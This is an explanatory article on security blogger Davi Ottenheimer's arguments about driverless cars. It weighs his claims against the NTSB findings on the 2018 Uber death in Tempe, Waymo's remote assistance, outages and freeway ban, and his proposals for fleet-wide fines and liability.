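# Davi Ottenheimer on driverless cars: automation, liability and safety statistics

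## Why Ottenheimer distrusts machines that make driving decisions

Davi Ottenheimer is a computer security practitioner and blogger who has argued since at least 2016 that people give driverless cars more authority than is justified. These cars rely on an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. A robotaxi is a driverless car for hire. The leading American operator is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and began as a Google project in 2009. It served 15 US cities by November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

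Ottenheimer has led security teams for more than 25 years and holds a master's degree in international history from the London School of Economics, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Davi Ottenheimer*. IANS Research's profile, also titled *Davi Ottenheimer*, lists jobs at Yahoo, the database company MongoDB and Inrupt, which works to give people control over their own data. He is also president of the consultancy flyingpenguin and posts his talks on its blog of the same name. The talks reflect his history degree, and one set of slides on intelligent machines covers the founding of the London police and the traffic signals of the 1860s.

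There is a good case for letting software drive, though Ottenheimer argues against it. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Software does not drink, tire or look at a phone. A company can also correct an error once and send the correction to every car it runs, whereas a person who learns from a near miss doesn't pass the lesson on to other drivers. Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and it reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have.

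Ottenheimer replies that people trust machines to be better than they are, and that the machines then "repeat the same mistakes we do, only faster". *2016 BSidesLV Ground Truth Keynote* (2016), his announcement of the talk in which he made this case, adds that avoidable disasters recur because people focus their machines narrowly and neglect the controls on safety decisions. Both sides rely on the fact that when one program drives thousands of cars, both corrections and flaws reach all of them. A fleet-wide fault, one present in every vehicle that runs the same version, has no real counterpart among human drivers, who make their mistakes separately.

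### Authoritomation

In a talk at BSides Las Vegas, a conference for hackers and security researchers, in August 2016, Ottenheimer warned that leaving choices about life and death to these systems could "create hell on earth", the journalist Wagenseil (2016) reported. He usually speaks in such strong terms. His argument centers on "authoritomation", a word he coined for transferring authority to automation. His slides, *Great Disasters of Machine Learning* (2016), spell it differently and recommend an alternative: "Choose Augmentation not Authorimation". Augmentation, in the ordinary sense of the word, gives a person a better tool and leaves that person in charge.

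Ottenheimer's main example was Joshua Brown, who died in May 2016 when his Tesla, steering on Autopilot, hit a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway. To argue that relying on a machine dulls attention, Ottenheimer used a video of a near miss that Brown had posted some weeks before the crash. A work truck ahead of Brown and slightly to his left drifted into his lane. Ottenheimer said an attentive driver would have seen the truck starting to merge, realised that he would soon be in its blind spot and reacted early. Brown wrote that he was not watching that direction and noticed the danger only when the car sounded a warning and swerved. Ottenheimer put the delay at 20 seconds and called the situation a "double blind spot", since neither driver knew the other was there.

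The system works well enough that the driver stops looking ahead and so no longer anticipates, which is the part of driving Ottenheimer thinks people do better than machines. The machine then reacts late, and an inattentive driver has to take over at the worst moment.

An obvious objection, which Wagenseil's report contains, is that the car saved Brown that day. A distracted driver without the system might have hit the truck. One video cannot show how often automation causes inattention and how often it makes up for inattention that was there anyway. The argument about inattention also doesn't apply as well to robotaxis, since a passenger in the back seat isn't driving. It applies better to safety drivers, whom companies employ to sit in test vehicles and take over when the system fails, like the one in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

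Wagenseil quotes Ottenheimer as saying the subject had moved from engineering into "philosophical issues of responsibility and authority". He held Tesla partly responsible for Brown's death, but thought Brown just as culpable for letting the car take over on the assumption that it drove better than he did. In one slide, Ottenheimer mentions a man caught sleeping with Autopilot on and remarks that nobody charged him with "Unauthorized Transfer of Responsibility". No such offence exists, which seems to be his point. In another slide, he calls for holding the "Algowner", apparently the owner of the algorithm, accountable. A better camera might have detected the trailer, but it would not have settled whether Brown was entitled to hand over the decision or who should answer for it afterwards.

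### Simple tests and a fleet of 50,000

Two years later, Ottenheimer took the question of authority further at a private engineering conference. In the abstract of *Security in a World of Intelligent Machines*, he asks whether anyone can explain the behaviour of the automated systems they run, "let alone why and how they were authorized". In his slides, he approaches the subject as a security specialist, starting with shared computers, where restricting what each user may do has long been normal, and then asking who gets the authority to set those restrictions.

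He says that information security can help avert deaths "through simple tests", and names three for machine vision: an eye chart, sign shape and maximum speed. The first two resemble checks an examiner might give a person applying for a licence. The third goes with a slide that shows a speed limit sign and the number 105 with the labels "expected" and "altered". He had used the same labels earlier for a telegram from 1899. The sender meant "No. Price too high", but without the full stop the message reads "No price too high", an instruction to pay anything. In both cases, a small change to the input could cause a dangerous action by a system that is otherwise working normally. The slides propose what to test but set no pass mark for any of the tests.

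His distinction between two kinds of authority is harder to use, because he defines each in one line and does not apply them to a car. In his definitions, inherent authority obeys rules about right and wrong and can be good, while controlled authority sets those rules and is itself neither good nor bad. He asks the audience which kind their own machine strategy fits, then lists three areas in which to test for inherent authority: authentication and authorisation, encryption, and audit. These are standard security controls, covering who may give a command, whether an outsider can read or tamper with it, and whether a record of it survives.

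In a quiz, he asked the room how they would stop an entire fleet of 50,000 or more driverless vehicles from following "kill & destroy orders". The slide gives no answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a much smaller fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. But the question does not depend on the exact number, because anyone who gained control of the channel through which a company commands its fleet might control every car in it, whereas a malicious driver controls only one.

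### The forecast of 2016

Ottenheimer also said at BSides that self-driving cars could barely handle a freeway, the easiest kind of driving, and predicted that they would not be able to deal with city traffic or a crowded parking lot, Wagenseil reported. His slides rank four environments from easiest to hardest: freeways, boulevards, residential streets and dense urban streets with pedestrians. Freeways are the easiest because everyone travels in the same direction at a similar speed. He wrote that machine-learning cars were "struggling at level 1".

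In support, he cited a December 2015 Google report on its test cars. About 90% of "disengagements", when a car left autonomous mode, had happened on streets rather than freeways. This figure is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that streets are harder for the cars unless one also knows how many miles they drove on each type of road.

Ottenheimer's forecast about cities failed as a guide to what the technology would manage within ten years. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets in November 2026. By June its cars had covered 82.4 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles, by Waymo's count. Those totals include some freeway driving, though the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025.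 The forecast can still be defended as a statement about the cars of 2016, since Wagenseil's account gives no date by which it was supposed to come true.

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic behind them on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

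The repeated errors lend Ottenheimer some support. The DMV cited similar incidents on May 18. Waymo paused its freeway service after those incidents, made corrections and gradually restored the service from late July, as Sataua recounts, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Three cars making the same error at one closure is also what one would expect from the phrase about repeating mistakes faster, if they shared the same software.

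His ranking could still be wrong. He placed freeways first because their traffic is uniform, but in both November incidents it was not. Workers occupied the lanes in one, and police were deliberately slowing traffic in the other. A ranking by type of road doesn't account for such situations. Waymo's cars handle a great deal of ordinary city driving and have failed in exceptional situations on roads that are normally simple. The ban stays until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

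### What still depends on people

The industry uses the term "remote assistance" for people who advise a robotaxi from a distance when it cannot resolve a situation alone. The automated driving system sends a request, a person looks at the information from the car and answers, and the system takes the answer into account and drives on. Waymo describes this as "advice, not control". It says its agents do not watch the cars continuously or drive them remotely, and that the system can reject their suggestions. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

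Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how often their cars need help, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing figures give a rough upper limit on the time its agents spend helping. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if no agent is ever idle. People therefore cannot be driving for much of the time, but the figures don't show how much depends on the moments when they step in.

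Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo had told the senator that its system can reject agents' suggestions, but it did not do so in this case. The report also found that half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas and needs only a local driver's licence, and that no federal standards govern this work.

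Commentators disagree about whether these people count as drivers. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that they do part of the driving. His example in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* is an agent who tells the car what colour a traffic light is. Waymo calls such information "just one additional input", and Koopman answers that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* argues instead that a robotaxi ought to be able to call on someone who understands how the world works, and that the alarm over this is misplaced. The two views are compatible, because asking for help is good design even though the person who supplies a decisive fact takes part in the driving.

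Waymo's own defence supports Ottenheimer's argument more strongly. The company tries to reassure people that its agents only advise the software, which may overrule them. If so, the software has final authority, which fits Ottenheimer's definition of authoritomation.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to get them off the road. The company suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

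Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But occasionally a car sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals out at once, the requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for a reply. Outside experts who spoke to Axios suspected that a loss of cellular service, which Waymo's post does not mention, had also cut cars off from the remote staff.

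An average of two minutes a ride does not protect against this. Staffing that copes with scattered requests fails when hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same hour, which will happen whenever one event creates the same uncertainty for all of them. Human drivers were also stuck in the gridlock, but none of them was waiting in a queue for permission to move. A commentary at Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

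The blackout is only a partial test of the scenario in Ottenheimer's quiz, in which somebody else controls the channel that carries commands to the fleet. Nobody had attacked Waymo's fleet, and the company directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. An operator can evidently halt its own fleet, though not instantly, as long as it still controls that channel.

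Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, concluded that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, she and Koopman also said that operators should face further permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Waymo promised better emergency procedures, but its main technical change was to make the cars less reliant on remote staff. It sent the whole fleet information about power outages so that the cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is probably the right approach for dark signals, since the cars had already crossed thousands of them, but Koopman was worried about an earthquake, for which Waymo has no comparable record.

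## The 2018 Uber death in Tempe and the question of blame

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel.

Ottenheimer responded on his blog while the story was still breaking. In *Self-Driving Uber Murders Pedestrian*, he wrote that Uber's engineers must now admit "their design decisions led to this easily predictable disaster". He supported this claim with a warning from 2016 and an argument about crosswalks.

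In December 2016, Ottenheimer had warned about an Uber that ran a red light in San Francisco as a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk. The New York Times, which he quotes, later reported from internal documents and two Uber employees that the car had been driving itself and that Uber's mapping programs had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the area.

Those failures show that Uber was testing immature software among pedestrians and had reason to know it. They are weaker evidence that a crash like the one in Tempe was likely, because that crash did not involve a red light. Uber's crash record gave little warning either. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) final report on the death, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars. In 33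 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car.

### "Walking outside of the crosswalk"

Early reports noted that Herzberg had not used a crosswalk. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle the day after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. Ottenheimer objected that the car industry had historically used this kind of reasoning to exonerate drivers, and wrote that the crosswalk "was developed specifically to shift blame away from drivers".

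One of his 2018 slides goes back further, to 1866, when J.P. Knight, a railway manager, proposed that a policeman in London operate red and green gas lamps and semaphore arms on a pole. Ottenheimer doesn't explain whom the signals were for, but according to Londonist's *London's Traffic Lights*, the arms stopped vehicles in every direction at once so that pedestrians could cross. Smithsonian Magazine's *Chaotic Traffic From Horse-Drawn Carriages Inspired the World's First Traffic Lights* reports that the signals didn't go up outside Parliament until December 1868.

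For the American history, Ottenheimer quotes Peter Norton, a University of Virginia historian, from a Vox article. Norton (2007) argues in *Street Rivals* that most Americans in 1910 thought streets were not for fast driving and held fast motorists solely responsible for the harm they did. Forty-two thousand people in Cincinnati signed petitions in 1923 for a device on every car that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. The frightened car industry paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it. Norton says this taught the industry that it had to change what people thought a street was for.

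The word "jaywalker" helped the car industry shift blame to pedestrians. A jay was a country bumpkin, and safety campaigns used the word to make pedestrians feel foolish. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and in New York a clown let a slow Model T bump him repeatedly. The carmakers' trade association also asked newspapers to fill in accident forms, then sent back its own conclusions about who was at fault. A 1925 Los Angeles traffic code, which other cities copied, allowed fines, but at first the police mostly blew whistles at jaywalkers and let passers-by laugh at them. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, suspected that much of the blame was "but a smoke screen, to hide motordom's own shortcomings".

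Norton therefore supports Ottenheimer on blame, but not on the origin of crosswalks. Crosswalks were already customary safe zones for pedestrians, and the industry promoted the idea that people on foot didn't belong anywhere else in the road. Police helped by using "jaywalker" for people who ignored their signals, and safety reformers helped by spreading the term in their own campaigns.

A rule with a self-interested origin can still be sensible on a 45 mph road at night. The NTSB found that Herzberg had broken Arizona law by crossing there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment, and listed her crossing as a contributing factor. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away, though the median also had brickwork that looked like a path. But Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway, and that duty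 applied even though Herzberg crossed illegally.

The police chief's explanation was wrong about visibility. Three days after she gave it, one of her officers stood near Herzberg's likely path at night, in dark clothes and with a bicycle. A second officer drove the crashed car slowly toward the spot and could see the first officer when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. The driver in this test knew where to look, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive safety driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react in time.

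### The last 5.6 seconds

The car detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away and tracked her until it hit her. It used radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Investigators reconstructed what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the system classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
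| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
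| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

The pause at 1.2 seconds was a deliberate feature that Uber called "action suppression". When avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software waited one second to check that the danger was real or to let the safety driver take over. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, although braking harder would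 have reduced the force of the impact.

A few months later, Ottenheimer wrote in his slides, "Had 6 Sec to Avoid Fatal Crash, Used None". The crash did come about six seconds after detection, but the car had less time than that to act because it needed about two seconds to stop. The NTSB calculated that full braking had to begin within 3.5 seconds of detection. "Used None" is nearly accurate, because the car slowed only a little before the emergency, and only because it was approaching a right turn.

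### Whether the software allowed for jaywalkers

The investigators wrote that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". If so, Uber had designed its software on the assumption that people don't cross outside crosswalks, the same assumption Ottenheimer was complaining about.

Other passages in the report qualify this. The software could recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk and predict from their movement that they would cross, but it could not assume from the start that someone there might intend to cross. Brad Ideas' *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* concludes that this flaw "played no role in this accident". A good argument for that view is that a rule about pedestrians makes no difference to an object the system never classifies as a pedestrian. The NTSB nonetheless listed the missing assumption as one of three reasons why the system failed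 to predict Herzberg's path, along with the wrong classifications and the discarded positions.

Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation does not settle the disagreement, because it tested the new software as a whole. The discarded positions are the more convincing explanation, because even a system that could not classify Herzberg could have determined from them that she was moving toward its lane.

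Uber did know that people jaywalk. It trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met them while testing. This is stronger evidence than the red lights for Ottenheimer's claim that the disaster was predictable. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, used almost the same words in a separate statement, calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". But he also blamed Vasquez's use of a phone and thought Herzberg bore some responsibility for her own safety.

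### The brakes Uber switched off

The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled this feature whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its own system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, in Britain, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly before impact.

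Uber had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's braking system, but the problems could be solved. After Herzberg's death, Uber's engineers moved their radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and left Volvo's system on. Ottenheimer's post does not mention Volvo's system, but Uber's decision to disable it is strong evidence for his claim about design decisions, because Uber removed a working safeguard and did not fully replace it.

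### The safety driver and her employer

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she hadn't touched it.

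Ottenheimer mentions the operator behind the wheel in his post but doesn't discuss what she should have done. This is a real gap, though he was writing before her phone records were public. It also seems inconsistent with his view in 2016 that Joshua Brown, the Tesla driver, was just as culpable as the company.

His talk about Brown helps explain Vasquez's behaviour. He had argued that drivers stop paying attention when automation works well, and the NTSB cites decades of research that supports this. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and it gets worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

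Uber did little to guard against complacency among its drivers. In autumn 2017 it went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video. In the video they did watch between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

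Uber had handed the driving to software but left a person responsible for the software's mistakes. "Authoritomation", Ottenheimer's word for giving authority to machines, describes only the transfer of the driving.

### Arizona's welcome

Another of Ottenheimer's slides is headed "Removing Brakes on Innovation: Kills a Woman". Below the heading, he quotes Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, contrasting his state with California and its regulations: "California may not want you, but we do."

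The NTSB agreed that Arizona had been lax. The state required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, so Uber never submitted one. Investigators listed the state transportation department's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. But by November 2019 Arizona still had not changed its rules, and other companies could test as Uber had.

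This evidence does not fully support the heading. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether stricter state rules make testing safer, and the red-light incidents happened in California. A serious application process might have made Uber explain how it would keep a lone driver alert, but nobody can say whether that would have prevented Herzberg's death.

### Who answered for the death

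Prosecutors decided in March 2019 not to criminally charge Uber, which had already settled a civil case with Herzberg's family. Streetsblog USA's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) described the decision as a signal that technology companies could take egregious risks without punishment.

Vasquez was the only person to face charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on August 27, 2020, and she pleaded not guilty that September (Shepardson, *Safety driver in fatal Arizona Uber self-driving car crash charged with homicide*, 2020). A conviction would have carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Under the plea deal, the offence would become a misdemeanour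 if she completed her probation (KTNV, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*).

There was a good case for prosecuting the safety driver. Her job was to watch the road, she knew that Uber banned phones, and she could have prevented the crash by paying attention. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Safety Driver Charged With Negligent Homicide in Arizona Test Incident* (2020) complained that the debate about what the software should have seen had drawn attention away from these points. Complacency explains why a driver's attention drifts, but she chose to start a television show.

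Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported street safety advocates' objection that the prosecution of Vasquez left out her employer, Uber, as well as the carmaker and the people who designed the road. The objection is most persuasive about Uber. Vasquez was responsible for one car on one night, whereas Uber decided how every car in its fleet would brake and how closely to supervise its drivers. Punishing her did nothing to correct those decisions. Uber did change them after the crash without a conviction, but only after suspending its tests and facing a federal investigation.

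The NTSB investigates safety and does not assign fault or legal liability, so its findings about what contributed to the crash do not make a legal case against Uber. They give even less support to Ottenheimer's word "murder", which implies an intent to kill. No investigator found such intent, and the original charge against Vasquez alleged only negligence. Uber limited its car's braking to avoid false alarms and relied on a person to make up for it, but hardly checked whether that person was watching the road.

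## Who should answer when a robotaxi breaks the law

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi that had made an illegal U-turn during a drunk-driving checkpoint. The officer found nobody in the driver's seat, spoke to Waymo's remote staff and let the car go. The department joked online that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". AutoSpies explains that California traffic law applied only to human drivers, so police could ticket a driverless car for parking violations but not for moving violations.

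Ottenheimer did not find this funny. In flyingpenguin's *Waymo is Murder*, which he wrote that autumn, he called it part of "the rebirth of corporate immunity for murder". "Murder" is again rhetoric, since none of the Waymo incidents he lists killed anybody. He objects to "selective personhood". American law treats a company as a person when it wants to speak, own property, enforce a contract or claim religious freedom, and he cites Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court decision on corporate political spending. He says the law stops treating the company as a person when its car breaks a traffic law.

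The obstacle, though, was mainly that California wrote its rules on moving violations for a driver. Legislators could close that gap without deciding whether companies are people. A parking ticket, by contrast, can go to whoever owns the car. San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 of them in 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets*, and the company pays them. The gap was also not nationwide. The school district in Austin, Texas, issued Waymo $300 tickets for passing stopped school buses, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

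### A traffic stop as a bug report

Ottenheimer's better argument comes from his own trade, computer security, where a bug report describes a flaw to the people who can fix it and many companies pay outsiders for such reports through "bug bounty" programmes. When one Waymo makes an illegal U-turn, Ottenheimer writes, "thousands might have that flaw". The officer at the roadside is therefore testing a commercial product for free, and the company has no duty to act on the result. In *Waymo is Murder*, his December 2025 reply to a New York Times essay, he called the difference between fleet-wide bugs and varied human error his "core point".

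Federal regulators reason in much the same way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of a single Waymo passing a school bus. Because Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened before. One person's offence would not support that conclusion about other motorists.

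But not every offence comes from shared software. In the school-bus case that Senator Markey's office described, a remote agent had given the car wrong information. Ottenheimer also counts a San Francisco crash in which a Waymo passenger opened a door into a cyclist. He blames the car's "Safe Exit system", and a better warning might have helped, but a person opened the door. Even a software fault affects only the cars that run the same version. Nobody can say how many cars share a fault until someone finds its cause, and a police officer can't do that at the roadside.

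### What Ottenheimer proposes

The post sets out these requirements:

- When software causes one car to commit a traffic violation, the company receives the citation multiplied by the size of its fleet, at escalating rates.
- A dangerous violation, such as driving into oncoming traffic or hitting a cyclist, grounds the fleet until independent auditors verify the fix. The company must also disclose the flaw and the fix publicly.
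- Executives face criminal liability if a pattern of dangerous violations shows wilful negligence.
- Every police encounter over a violation triggers an investigation within 48 hours and an entry in a public federal database. The company has to explain the root cause, pass an independent check of its fix and pay a penalty to the police department.
- A company that fails to fix a documented pattern within 90 days loses its permits until it complies.
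- Regulators can audit the code, and injured people can obtain it for their lawsuits.

He puts the last of these under the heading "Restore the 1866 Principle", named after the London signals that stopped traffic for pedestrians. In the same section, he says that the lack of a human driver should be no defence in a criminal or civil case.

The first proposal is ambiguous. Ottenheimer says to multiply by fleet size, but his example is a company in which 1,000 vehicles "have the dangerous flaw". The fleet size and the number of flawed vehicles are the same only if every car runs the same software.

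### The arithmetic of the multiplier

If the fine for an illegal U-turn were $100, an invented figure, a company with 1,000 cars would pay $100,000 for one U-turn, and a company with 3,000 cars would pay $300,000. Escalation would then raise those sums, but Ottenheimer gives no rates.

San Francisco's parking tickets are the best evidence that ordinary fines are too small. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the city fined Waymo $957,008 between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. That is about $115 a ticket. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, and the number rose sevenfold in a year. Fleet growth explains some of the increase. But 577 of the tickets since January 2025 came from one stretch of road near Pier 39, and a person who got a few tickets there would probably park somewhere else. In the comments under his post, Ottenheimer took Waymo's 2024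 parking record as proof that robots follow rules "only when there are consequences", but the later figures suggest that small fines have little effect.

His multiplier has its own flaw, because it penalises large fleets twice. A company with more cars will commit more violations even if each car drives equally well, and the scheme then multiplies each violation by a larger number. The table assumes that police catch one violation a year for every 1,000 cars. The last row shows the fleet size Waymo hopes to reach within 14 months, up from about 4,000 cars in October 2026.

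| Fleet | Fine for one violation | Violations a year | Total fines a year | Fines per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 | $100 |
| 3,000 | $300,000 | 3 | $900,000 | $300 |
| 20,000 | $2,000,000 | 20 | $40,000,000 | $2,000 |

The total grows with the square of the fleet size, so the scheme would hardly penalize a small company, even one with immature software. A Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, and the resulting recall covered three vehicles, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. If those three cars were the fleet, a $100 fine would become $300.

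The fine per citation is also the same whether a flaw appears once in ten million miles or every day. Common faults would attract more citations, but fleet size could easily outweigh that effect. If the multiplier is meant to make up for violations that police never see, it should reflect how many they miss. If officers caught one illegal U-turn in 50, the right fine would be $5,000 whatever the size of the fleet.

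The scheme might also discourage companies from admitting software faults, because only those fines are multiplied by the number of cars. A company with 3,000 cars would pay $100 if it could blame a dirty sensor and $300,000 if it admitted to a bug. Bug bounties, by contrast, reward people who reveal flaws. Independent investigators with access to the code would limit this temptation, which is a reason to adopt those proposals first. If the penalties go to police departments, as Ottenheimer wants, the departments gain a large financial interest in what the investigators find. All these objections are inferences from the design of the scheme, which no state appears to have tried.

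### Notices, permits and lawsuits

Ottenheimer ends by saying that control over these cars belongs to "nobody you can vote for, sue, or arrest". Earlier, he dismisses California's planned notices of noncompliance as having no penalties or enforcement mechanism.

Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it, according to the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025). Under the DMV's rules, the deadline is 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous, and the department can demand more information about the incident.

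Ottenheimer was right that the notices carry no fine. The California State Assembly paper says that they have "no specified penalties" and that it is unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. It points out that a person's traffic tickets bring fines and eventually a suspended licence. The reporting procedure is also weak, because the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers after a traffic stop, and the rules rely on the company to report itself. The company still has a reason to comply, because California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company may lose its permit over a late notice.

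Ottenheimer blames carmakers' lobbying for the lack of citations, but the Judicial Council of California, the policymaking body of the state's courts, also contributed to this weakness. An earlier version of the bill would have made manufacturers liable for any traffic violation by their driverless cars. The council opposed that version in August 2024, in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024).

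Ottenheimer was wrong, however, to write that regulators had only "toothless 'notices'", and he had reason to know it. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors had stopped funding it by the time Ottenheimer wrote.

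Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did because the step was so drastic. The new rules also let it reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, bar its cars from a type of road, or require a person in the car. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose a restriction immediately, and the restriction stays in force while the company appeals. The Associated Press reported that the DMV used the same phrase for Waymo's freeway ban in November. The DMV can also suspend every car subject to an open federal recall of its driving system. If the fault affected the whole fleet, this could amount to the grounding Ottenheimer wants.

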